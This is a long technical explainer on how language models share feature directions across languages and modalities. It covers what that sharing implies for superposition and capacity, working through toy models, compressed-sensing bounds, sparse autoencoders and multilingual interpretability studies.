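# What feature sharing across languages and modalities implies about superposition and model capacity

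## Features, neurons and superposition

A neural network shares features when it uses one internal representation for the same concept in different kinds of input, such as English text, Korean text and photographs. Researchers have reported feature sharing in multilingual networks and in multimodal networks, which accept more than one kind of input, such as text and images. Superposition is the idea that a layer may store more properties of its input than it has dimensions by representing them along overlapping directions. Both are topics in interpretability research, which studies what trained networks represent and compute internally.

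Limited capacity links feature sharing to superposition. A network that uses one representation of a concept for every language seems to need less room than one that learns the concept separately for each language. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) says that abstractions covering many languages would be "more parameter-efficient" than a separate copy of each grammatical feature per language. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) likewise treats overlap between languages in the neurons most selective for a concept as a sign of compression.

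Many neurons respond to odd mixtures of input, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls this mixing "a direct consequence of superposition".

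Feature sharing alone does not show that a model saves capacity, because the size of any saving depends on which resource one counts. Neurons that respond to several features are also not enough to establish superposition, because they can occur even in a layer with enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

### One concept in three inputs

Suppose a model receives the English word "dog", the Korean word for dog, and a photograph of a dog. At each layer, the model turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized language model, has 4,096 activations between layers for each token (a word or piece of a word). The list is a vector, so we can picture each input as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

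The model could represent the three inputs with a separate code, which has one direction each for dog-in-English, dog-in-Korean and dog-in-a-photograph. Or it could use a shared code, with one direction for "dog" and one each for "English", "Korean" and "photograph". An English mention of a dog is then the sum of the "dog" and "English" directions. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) draw a similar contrast in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They argue that models place inputs with similar meanings close together in a common space, whatever the type of data, instead of dividing the activation space into a disjoint region for each type.

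In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a direction in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to English descriptions, to pictures of the bridge, and to the opening sentence of its Wikipedia article in languages including Korean, Japanese, Russian and Greek. But images and text may not always share directions. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) uses a model of image and text embeddings in which a picture of a dog and its caption can contain the same concepts at the same strengths but represent them along different directions.

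### Directions and neurons

All of this assumes that activations are sums. In the usual notation, a layer's activation vector is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …, or h = Σ fᵢwᵢ.

Each fᵢ is the value of one feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "mentions a dog" or "the text is in Korean". The value is zero when the property is absent. Each wᵢ is the direction that represents that feature. The idea that networks represent features as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it may not hold for every concept. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) cites work in which the days of the week lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane.

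A neuron is a single coordinate of h, taken after the layer's nonlinearity, a simple function that the layer applies to each coordinate separately. This separate treatment gives training some incentive to align features with the coordinate axes. Elsewhere in a language model the axes are arbitrary, because one could rotate all the activations and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the model's behavior. Brinkmann and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly, for a coordinate of any hidden vector.

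A layer with three neurons is enough to show the difference between a neuron and a direction. Let the direction for "dog" be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the direction for "Korean" be (0, 0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1. The middle neuron responds to dogs in any language and also to Korean text on any subject, so it is polysemantic. To read a feature, a later layer can take the dot product of h with that feature's direction: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. An English mention of a dog gives a "dog" reading of 1, ignoring the direction for English. Korean text with no dog in it gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, although the correct answer is 0. That error is interference, and it arises because the two directions are not perpendicular. For directions of length 1, reading feature i returns

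fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ), summed over the other features j.

Interference therefore needs two things at once: an overlap between directions, and another feature that is active on the same input.

### The toy model

A space with m dimensions can have at most m directions that are all perpendicular to each other. If a network represents more than m features in that space, some of their directions must overlap, which makes those features interfere with each other. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a very small network to find out when training would lead it to represent extra features despite this interference.

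They generated the features artificially, so there was no doubt about what the features were. Each value fᵢ is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. A matrix W compresses the whole list of values f into a shorter vector h = Wf, and the columns of W are the feature directions. The network then tries to rebuild the list from h with the same matrix, a bias b (a constant added to each reading) and a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of

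‖f − ReLU(WᵀWf + b)‖²,

the squared difference between the original list and the rebuilt one. Elhage and colleagues also multiplied each feature's error by an importance, since some features of real data help a model's predictions more than others do.

The ReLU matters because without it, any overlap, positive or negative, adds to the loss, and the network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. In one experiment with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the network without a ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest.

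The ReLU removes much of the interference. Suppose that only feature 1 is active, with value 1. The reading for the inactive feature 2 is w₁ · w₂ + b₂ before the ReLU. If the dot product is negative, the ReLU correctly sets the reading to zero. If the dot product is slightly positive, say 0.1, a bias of −0.1 cancels it and the reading is again zero. However, the bias also lowers the reading when feature 2 is active, from 1 to 0.9. It also can't cancel all the interference when several features are active. If two active features each overlap with feature 2 by 0.1, the reading is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 when it should be zero.

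Sparsity, or how rarely a feature is active, therefore strongly affects how many features the network represents. When features are rare, most inputs contain few of them, and the ReLU can remove interference from the readings. Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

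A later paper, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), describes what lies between these outcomes in the same model. It gives all features equal importance and counts how many the network represents. If the count is no larger than the number of dimensions, the features' directions can be perpendicular. Above that number, the directions have to overlap, and the network may still leave some features out. The representation is full only when the network represents every feature.

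Because the loss is an average, it can be low even when the network fails on unusual inputs. Shi and colleagues give the example of three feature directions in a plane at 120° to each other. If one feature is active, the ReLU recovers it exactly. If all three are equally active, the directions cancel and h is zero, just as it is when no feature is active, so the two inputs can't be distinguished from h. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) therefore studies when such a network can represent every sparse input well, and treats mean squared error as only one way to approach the question.

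### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case can be done by hand. Take two features that are either absent (0) or present (1), such as "mentions a dog" and "mentions a tax form". Each is active with probability p, independently of the other, and the layer has a single dimension. Elhage and colleagues' opposed code writes one feature in the positive direction and the other in the negative direction, so h = f₁ − f₂. The network reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). With p = 0.01, the possibilities are:

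| Active features | h | Readings | Squared error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.9801 |
| Only the first | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Only the second | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Both | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 | 0.0001 |

The code errs only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². It then misses both, so the expected total error is 2p², or 0.0002. Giving the whole dimension to one feature and always reading the other as absent has an expected error of p, or 0.01, which is 50 times higher. The opposed code has the lower error for any p below one half, but the ratio shrinks as the features become more common.

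The comparison depends less on the features' relative importance than on their independence. If errors on the second feature count for less, dropping it adds less to the weighted error. At p = 0.01, however, the opposed code still has the lower weighted error unless the second feature is about a hundred times less important than the first. The probability of a collision is p² only if the features coincide by chance, and features that often occur together would collide far more often.

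How well a feature can be recovered also depends on the method of reading. Shi and colleagues measure recovery by R², the share of a feature's variance that a reading accounts for. At p = 0.01, the ReLU reading reaches an R² of about 0.99 for each feature. The best linear reading, which can only scale h and add a constant, stays at 0.5 however rare the features are. A linear probe (a linear predictor that researchers fit to activations) could therefore score poorly on a feature that the layer stores almost perfectly.

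### Superposition without mixed neurons, and the reverse

Elhage and colleagues describe superposition as having more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition with two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, meaning that their dot product is not zero. A single method of reading must also recover every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance, which excludes sets where overlap has caused information to be lost. The two features above meet both conditions at a tolerance of 5%, since an R² of 0.99 is above 0.95. A set can meet both conditions with fewer features than dimensions, so showing that a layer holds more features than dimensions also requires counting the features.

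Superposition in a layer of neurons always produces some neurons that respond to more than one feature, because two feature directions can overlap only if at least one neuron takes part in both. But finding such neurons does not show that a layer is in superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that a layer can have only as many features as dimensions and still write them along directions that do not match its neurons.

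When neurons each respond to several features, a layer can seem to have too few dimensions for its features even if it has enough. Suppose two features each have their own neuron, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45° gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so each neuron now responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere and a dot product recovers each value exactly. Neurons that cannot go below zero can also represent the features this way if their activations vary around a positive resting level.

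Training can also favour mixed neurons directly. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together. Each feature is followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's word with certainty and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. But nothing can recover the individual features from this mixed neuron, because it gives the same output for both features in a pair.

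Shi and colleagues describe another way mixed neurons can arise, even when a layer is wide enough for every feature to have its own neuron. Random starting weights happen to put several features on the same neuron, and a penalty on activity, or noise during training, keeps them there. According to their survey, no study has measured how much each of these mechanisms contributes to the mixed neurons of a trained model.

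### Sparse autoencoders

In the toy model one can read the feature directions off the matrix W. In a real model nobody knows them in advance, and most of the evidence about shared directions comes from a tool for estimating them, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second, smaller-purpose network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, plus an error:

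h = c + Σ zᵢdᵢ + error.

Each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, zᵢ is how strongly that direction is active, and c is a constant. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the total activity of the latents, which pushes most of the zᵢ to zero on any given input. The Golden Gate Bridge direction is one latent in a dictionary of about 34 million. Templeton and colleagues report that fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token and that the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

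A latent is an estimate of a feature. Part of the activation stays in the error term, and the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. Results can also change with the random seed, the number that sets an SAE's starting weights. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that only about 30% of latents recur when researchers retrain the same SAE with another seed. But agreement depends on the dictionary and the test, and Shi and colleagues cite a comparison of two small dictionaries in which 94% of latents had a close match. The instability also looks less damaging in light of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which reports that the recurring latents account for most of the reconstruction and that the others tend to fall within the same low-dimensional regions from run to run, even though their individual directions differ.

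*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Shi et al., 2026) reports that SAEs with key parts frozen at random values come close to fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations, so good scores do not establish that an SAE has found the model's own features. Dictionary size also affects which features appear. A dictionary with too few latents can merge correlated features into one latent, while a large dictionary can split one feature among several. A single latent that responds to dogs in English and Korean is therefore evidence for a shared direction but not proof of one, and two separate latents do not prove that the model has two separate directions.

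## How much capacity a shared direction saves

A shared code needs far fewer directions than a separate code. With C concepts and L languages, the separate code has C × L directions and the shared code has C + L. For 100,000 concepts and 50 languages, the separate code has 5,000,000 directions and the shared code has 100,050, about fifty times fewer. Adding another language would add 100,000 directions to the separate code and one to the shared code.

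Shi and colleagues list seven meanings of "capacity". These include the number of features per dimension, the number of dimensions a decoder needs to read the features back, the number of different messages a layer can hold at a given numerical precision, and the number of functions a network can compute. Cutting the number of directions fiftyfold reduces the dimensions needed by less than a third, but it could reduce the parameters needed by much more.

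### Dimensions

Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a mostly empty list of numbers from a few measurements, gives an estimate of how many dimensions a layer needs when its features are sparse. Suppose there are d features, of which at most k are active on any input. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, restate the classical result that a number of dimensions proportional to

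k log(d/k)

is enough to recover every value exactly. The decoder has to search for the list with the smallest total activity that fits the activations, which takes more work than a dot product.

Say a passage mentions 20 concepts, all in one language. The separate code then has 20 active directions out of 5,000,000. The shared code has 21 out of 100,050, because the language direction is active too. With natural logarithms, and without the constant of proportionality, the formula gives:

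- separate code: 20 × ln(5,000,000/20) ≈ 249
- shared code: 21 × ln(100,050/21) ≈ 178

The shared code has one-fiftieth as many directions but needs about 28% fewer dimensions. Only the ratio of the two dimension counts is meaningful, because the missing constant could make both several times larger.

The saving is small because a high-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in m dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√m, which is 1/64, or 0.016, in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B. For any fixed limit on the overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of directions. The natural logarithm is 15.4 for 5,000,000 directions and 11.5 for 100,050.

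Using fewer directions also does little to reduce the smallest possible overlap. Among d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))) or more, a result called the Welch bound. In 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is 0.0156 for the separate code and 0.0153 for the shared code.

Interference on any one input is also about the same in the two codes. Suppose the directions are random and every active feature has the value 1. With k active directions in m dimensions, the reading of an inactive feature is a sum of k small overlaps, some positive and some negative, with a typical size of √(k/m). In 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.070 for the separate code, which has 20 active directions, and 0.072 for the shared code, which has 21. The number of stored directions matters only because each inactive feature is another chance of an unusually large error.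 The largest false reading would be about 0.36 in the separate code and 0.31 in the shared one, so a threshold of 0.5 would separate active features from inactive ones in both.

Linear decoders need more dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that the number must grow almost in proportion to k², where k is the number of active features, if a single linear reading has to work on every input. On the worst input, the errors from all k features have the same sign, so each overlap must be below ε/k to keep the total error below ε. Overlaps that small require on the order of (k/ε)² log d dimensions. Adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU to the reading does not help much.

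Fewer dimensions are needed if the reading only has to work on most inputs, because errors with different signs partly cancel. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that on the order of k log d dimensions are then enough. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* reports a similar difference for the toy model's ReLU decoder. With well-spread directions in m dimensions, that decoder can identify up to about m/log d active features if they are chosen at random. With random directions and the worst possible choice of active features, it is guaranteed to identify only up to about √(m/log d).

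| Decoder | Dimensions needed, up to a constant | Separate code | Shared code | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the list with least activity, every input | k log(d/k) | 249 | 178 | 28% |
| Linear reading, most inputs | k log d | 308 | 242 | 22% |
| Linear reading, every input | k² log d | 6,170 | 5,077 | 18% |

The constants differ from row to row, so the table can compare the two codes under one decoder but not one decoder with another.

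With its extra dimensions, the separate code can represent a passage in which each of the 20 concepts appears in a different language. The calculation for the shared code allowed only one language per passage. Specifying any 20 of 5,000,000 directions takes about 384 bits, while specifying 20 concepts and one language takes about 277. The extra 107 bits specify a language for each of the other 19 concepts. If a decoder could assume that every passage was in a single language, both codes would have the same number of possibilities to distinguish, and most of the gap in dimensions should disappear.

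Sharing can even require more dimensions. If only one concept is ever active at a time, the same formula gives about 15 dimensions for the separate code and 22 for the shared code, which always has a language direction active as well. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes this as a conflict between superposition and composition, where composition means representing something by several features that are active together. A shared code relies on composition, since every mention of a dog combines a concept with a language. By Olah's rough count, m bits can store a number of items exponential in m if the items never combine, but only m features if the features can combine freely.

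The saving in dimensions is much larger when the activations are not sparse. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences. Five parallel hidden processes produced each sequence, and a model had to track the likely state of each process to predict the next token. Each process has a three-dimensional state that can vary in two dimensions. A joint representation, which covers every combination of the five states, needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. A factored representation, which tracks each process separately, needs 5 × 2 = 10. The trained transformers used about 10. Superposition would do little to reduce the dimensions the joint representation needs here, because many combinations are possible at once, so most of its values are not zero.

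Factoring loses information, however, unless the factors are independent given the tokens the model has seen. Suppose a model reads the word "gift" with no context and ignores capital letters. It could be the English word for a present or the German word for poison. A factored representation can record that English and German are equally likely, and that "present" and "poison" are equally likely, but not that the meaning must be "present" if the language is English and "poison" if it is German.

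### Neurons and parameters

Besides storing features and reading them back, the network has to compute new features from old ones. For example, it might detect that a text mentions a guide dog when the features for "dog" and "blindness" are both active. With a shared code, the network needs this step only once, whereas with a separate code for each language it needs fifty copies, each with its own input and output directions.

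Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove lower bounds on the size of a network that computes many features at once. The bounds cover certain families of tasks, in which every feature is either on or off. In the family called 2-AND, a task is an ordered list of pairs of input features, and the network must output whether both members of each pair are on. In the family called Neural Permutation, the network must output its input features in a different order. A single architecture has to be able to perform every task in the family, and only its parameters may change from task to task. To compute d features, such a network needs at least on the order of

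√(d log d) neurons and d log d parameters.

The proof is a counting argument. Different tasks need different parameter settings, and there are d! ways to order d outputs. The parameters must therefore hold at least log₂(d!) bits, which is roughly d log₂ d. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least that fast. A network with a fixed number of layers, each connecting n neurons to n others, has on the order of n² parameters, so n must grow at least as fast as √(d log d). The bounds do not depend on the activation function, and they still hold if the network gets a fixed share of the test inputs wrong, as long as that share is below one half.

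When the number of features drops from 5,000,000 to 100,050, the lower bound falls by a factor of about 67 for parameters and about 8 for neurons. The parameter bound falls by more than the roughly fiftyfold drop in features because its logarithmic term also shrinks.

These are ratios between lower bounds, not measured savings. A real network may need much more than the minimum, and the excess may differ between the two codes. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the bounds, with on the order of √d log d neurons and d log² d parameters. The neuron count falls by a factor of about 9 and the parameter count by about 90, so the estimates change little if one uses the construction instead of the bound. However, the basic construction allows only two active inputs at a time, and the size of the extended version grows exponentially with the number of active inputs.

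The bounds also assume that the order of the outputs matters, and they apply to a whole family of tasks. Shi and colleagues point out that a network built for one particular task can be much smaller. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) studies a network that computes the AND of every pair of inputs. There is only one such task for a given number of inputs, so the parameters do not have to specify which pairs to use. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Shi and colleagues give the network's width as roughly the square root of the number of inputs, or about the fourth root of the number of outputs, even when the inputs are in superposition.

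The saving in parameters therefore depends on how irregular the computation is. Facts about the world look more like an arbitrary list of pairs than like the rule "every pair", which is a reason to expect sharing to save the most in parameters. A cruder count also suggests this. If a model's weights held a separate list of 4,096 numbers for each direction, 5,000,000 directions would take 20.5 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Llama-3-8B has. The shared code would take 410 million. But a model need not store its directions as separate lists, so this count is not a lower bound.

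### How features compete for dimensions

Capacity can also mean the share of a dimension that each feature receives. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all the features, including i itself. (Cᵢ has nothing to do with C, the number of concepts.) If a direction is perpendicular to all the others, only the term for i is left in the sum and Cᵢ is 1. Two opposite directions in one dimension have a capacity of ½ each, and the five directions of a pentagon have ⅖ each. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, use the same formula, and treat a value near 1 as a sign that the feature has a dimension to itself.

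The capacities of all the features add up to at most the number of dimensions. Sharing directions does not raise this limit, but it leaves fewer features to divide the capacity among. In 4,096 dimensions, the average capacity is at most 0.0008 in the separate code and 0.04 in the shared code. This fifty-fold difference does not imply fifty times less interference, because the capacity formula includes overlaps with every stored feature, even those that are almost never active at the same time.

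Scherlis and colleagues treat training as dividing a fixed amount of capacity among features. If a little more capacity for one feature would lower the loss more than the same amount for another, moving some capacity to the first feature lowers the total loss. When the loss is at its minimum, all the features that share dimensions therefore have the same marginal gain, which is the fall in loss from a small increase in capacity. A feature gets a dimension to itself if its marginal gain is still above this shared value once it has the whole dimension, and gets no capacity if its marginal gain is below that value even at zero capacity.

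A shared direction is active more often than a language-specific one. Suppose the "dog" feature is active on one token in 10,000, and the model sees fifty languages equally often. A shared "dog" direction is active at that same rate, while a separate direction for each language is active on only one token in 500,000. The shared direction affects the loss on fifty times as many tokens, so reading it accurately matters more. But because it is less sparse, its overlap with other directions also causes interference more often.

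The two effects largely cancel in a small model that Scherlis and colleagues solve exactly. It has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its input features, which are independent of each other and rescaled to have the same variance. The weight vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Sparsity enters through the kurtosis κ, a measure of how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. For a feature that is active with probability p, the kurtosis is proportional to 1/p. Features share dimensions if κ is above 3 and

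2λ/(κ − 1) < vᵢ < λ,

where λ depends on how strong the competition for dimensions is. Below this range the model ignores a feature, and above it the feature gets a whole dimension.

Suppose each concept is split evenly among fifty languages. If the features are as strong as before when active, the rescaled importance of each one falls by a factor of fifty and its kurtosis rises by the same factor. When all concepts are equally important, λ hardly changes. The lower limit falls along with vᵢ, so the model does not start to ignore the split features. The upper limit stays the same, so they are much further from getting a dimension of their own.

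Splitting the concepts barely changes the loss from interference. In this model, that loss is the sum of 2nᵢ²/Cᵢ over all features, where nᵢ is the squared length of direction i. Splitting divides both nᵢ and Cᵢ by about fifty, which makes each term about fifty times smaller, but there are also fifty times as many terms.

So a model of this kind gains very little capacity from pooling a concept's frequency over languages. If anything, assuming independent features overstates the capacity that separate directions for each language would need. A Korean mention of a dog and a French mention of a cat rarely occur together, and Ivanov and colleagues note that a model can efficiently reuse dimensions for such features. Apart from capacity, pooling may still help because examples from all fifty languages can train the same direction.

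### Room for more languages

Multilingual models of a fixed size often get worse as their training covers more languages, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. A common explanation is that the model runs out of room. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, examine this explanation for embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole word or text. They ask how many dimensions a space needs if it is to satisfy three conditions:

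- Within each language, the concepts have the same order of similarity as in a reference space. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in the reference space, the same must be true in German.
- A concept in one language is closer to its translation in any other language than to any different concept in any language.
- Any two different points are at least a fixed angle apart, so the model cannot put all the translations of a word in the same place.

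Bafna and colleagues prove that the minimum number of dimensions grows in proportion to log L. Their construction is a shared code. Take the vector z for a concept from the reference space, and join to it an offset vector u for the language, written in new coordinates of its own. If z has length 1 and u has length r, the embedding is

x = (z, u)/√(1 + r²).

Because the concept and the language use different coordinates, the similarity of two embeddings splits into two parts:

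x · x′ = (z · z′ + u · u′)/(1 + r²).

Within one language, u · u′ is always r², so the order of similarity depends only on the concepts and the first condition holds. The language offsets must be fairly similar to each other to meet the second condition, but not so similar that they violate the third. If they differed too much, changing a word's language would move it further than changing its meaning.

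If r = 1 and different concepts in the reference space have a cosine similarity below 0.9, the offsets can have similarities between 0.9 and 0.99. The English and Korean words for "dog" then have a similarity of at least (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95, while "dog" and "cat" in English have a similarity below (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.95.

The number of offsets that fit within these limits grows exponentially with the number of new dimensions, so L languages need only on the order of log L new dimensions. For 7,000 languages, roughly the number in the world, Bafna and colleagues show that 30 extra dimensions are enough. They give all the offsets one large coordinate in common and choose the other 29 at random. The chance that a given pair breaks the limits is about 3 in 100 million. There are about 24.5 million pairs, so the chance that at least one pair breaks them is at most 0.82. Since this is below 1, some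 arrangement must work. No method can do better than logarithmic growth, because the L versions of a single concept must already be a fixed angle apart.

The theorem shows that an aligned space needs few dimensions, but it does not show that alignment saves any. The second condition requires translations to be close together, which rules out a separate code with unrelated directions. Without the first and second conditions, a separate code would also need few dimensions. C × L points fit a fixed angle apart in a number of dimensions proportional to log(C × L), which is log C + log L, so the number of dimensions again grows logarithmically with the number of languages.

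The proof also assumes that every language has the same concepts with the same relations between them. Concepts that exist in only one language would take up more room. The theorem establishes what geometry is possible, not what training finds, and Bafna and colleagues saw embeddings deteriorate in some of their experiments as they added languages.

### What sharing cannot save

A model that handles 50 languages has to store the word for each concept in each language. Apart from names, loanwords and similar words in related languages, these words are arbitrary, so the model can't derive the Korean word for dog from the concept and the language. With 100,000 concepts, that makes 5,000,000 words. If each word is one of 100,000 possible tokens, specifying it takes about 17 bits, and the whole vocabulary takes about 83 million bits. This is only about 10 megabytes, while the parameters of Llama-3-8B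 take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Both codes need the same amount of storage for these words, so the 67-fold reduction can apply only to computation that does not depend on the language, such as working out that a guide dog is a dog.

Choosing the right word can also take an extra step of computation in a shared code. The word "gift" should get a high score for "present" in English and "poison" in German, but a low score for "present" in German and "poison" in English. A linear reading of a shared code cannot do this, because each score would be one number for the concept plus one for the language, so the two high scores would have to have the same sum as the two low ones. In a separate code, a linear reading can pick out the two correct pairs. Olah gives the same example with colours and shapes. If a layer has a unit for each combination, a later neuron can respond to black circles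 and white triangles but not to white circles or black triangles. If the layer instead has separate units for colours and shapes, the neuron cannot do this with a linear function.

Addition also fails when one vector has to carry two concepts in two languages. Suppose a sentence mentions a dog in English and a cat in Korean. In a shared code, its vector is

dog + English + cat + Korean,

which is also the vector for a Korean mention of a dog and an English mention of a cat. Since the two vectors are identical, no decoder can tell which language goes with which concept. The separate code has no such difficulty, because dog-in-English and cat-in-Korean have directions of their own.

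Transformers avoid some of these cases because they keep a separate vector for each token. The problem still occurs when one vector has to summarise a longer text, or when a task involves two languages. In translation, for example, the sum "French + English" does not specify which language to translate from. A model could solve this by using one set of directions for the input language and another for the output language, which would raise the total from 100,050 directions to 100,100.

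## Testing whether languages share a direction

Every saving calculated so far depends on the model using the same direction for a concept in every language. Researchers can test this in three ways, listed here from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

- Firing on translations: one SAE latent is active on a word and on its translations.
- Cosine similarity: researchers estimate a concept's direction separately in each language, and the estimates are nearly parallel.
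- Intervention: removing the direction does the same damage in every language, or swapping its value between translations does almost none.

A latent that fires on translations may have merged separate directions, or it may respond to something else the translations share, such as a number or a full stop.

Cosine similarity compares the directions themselves, but the result depends on how researchers estimate them. Suppose that "dog", "tax form", "English" and "Korean" are perpendicular directions of length 1. Then dog + English and dog + Korean have a cosine of 0.5, although the "dog" direction is identical in both. The vectors dog + English and tax form + English have the same cosine, although they share only the language direction. Researchers can cancel the language direction by taking the average activation on text that mentions dogs and subtracting the average on other text in the same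 language.

Two directions can be far more similar than chance and still have little in common. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a cosine similarity of 0.3 would be far above chance, but only 9% of each direction's squared length would lie along the other.

Testing a claim about capacity requires an intervention, and removing a direction is more informative than strengthening it. If strengthening a direction makes the model write plurals in both English and French, then both languages use that direction. But the model could still have another direction for French plurals alone, in which case sharing saves little capacity. If removing the shared direction leaves the model unable to distinguish French plurals from singulars, then it has no separate French direction to fall back on. Even this result would only show that the model uses fewer directions. Sharing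 also saves parameters only if later layers process the direction with the same weights in every language.

### Latents that fire in many languages

Tiny Aya is a language model with 3.35 billion parameters that Cohere Labs built for more than 70 languages. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* (2026) trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on layer 28 of the model's 36 layers, then ran it on about 1,000 sentences, each in 61 languages. It classed 12,504 latents (76%) as universal because they fired broadly across languages and scripts. Another 975 (6%) fired mainly in one script, and 226 (1.4%) mainly in one language. Nearly all the others were mixed.

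Cohere Labs first counted 941 language-specific latents, of which 752 were specific to Irish. The researchers required at least 60% of a latent's firing to be in one language, which favoured languages that activate many latents. An average Irish token activates about 645 latents, compared with 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati. A latent that makes up the same small share of all activity in Irish and in Gujarati therefore fires about seven times as often in Irish. If these were the only two languages, Irish would account for 88% of its firing. The researchers corrected for this by giving every language the same total amount of firing, which reduced the count to 226. Irish still accounted for 93 of those, and 40 of the 61 languages had one latent or none.

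Even the corrected percentages are not shares of the model's capacity, partly because they count a latent for a rare surname the same as one that fires on every word of a language. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) identified 540 language-specific latents among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. That is 0.03% of the dictionary, but the count includes only latents that fire on more than 10% of the tokens in some language. Across 15 languages and 16 layers, the 540 latents average about 2.25 per language in each layer, where the SAE allows only 32 active latents at a time. If those 2.25 latents were always on, they would make up 7% of the active ones.

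The percentages also depend on thresholds. Researchers at Cohere Labs trained the Tiny Aya SAE to use an average of 64 latents per token, but the version they analysed has a looser threshold and uses about 140. As a result, some weakly active latents fire in many languages and count as universal. The researchers did not try other cut-offs for the four groups, and they treat the finding that universal latents dominate as more reliable than the figure of 76%.

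The share of latents that are universal also doesn't translate directly into the number of directions or dimensions saved. If Tiny Aya needed 61 separate directions in place of each universal latent, the total number of directions would rise from 16,384 to about 767,000, or 47 times as many. The number of dimensions needed would rise only 1.8 times under the formula k log(d/k), where k is the 140 active latents and d is the total number of directions.

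Weighting each latent by how often it fires removes one of these problems. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this for every layer of several models in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. A cross-layer transcoder resembles an SAE, but it models computation instead of rebuilding activations. It reads the activations that enter a layer's MLP, the part of the layer that contains its neurons, and uses them to help predict the outputs of that MLP and later ones.

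Harrasse and colleagues trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. They scored each latent by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages, then averaged the scores in each layer, weighted by firing rate. The average was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. This held for every mixture of languages and for Llama 3.2 1B. A model trained without English had the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, so a dominant language is not necessary for sharing. A smaller model with four layers did not show the pattern.

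In the late layers, a few latents that fire on at least half of a language's tokens help determine the output language. When Harrasse and colleagues switched these latents off for one language and on for another, words in the second language became much more likely. Getting the model to predict exactly the right word usually took further changes.

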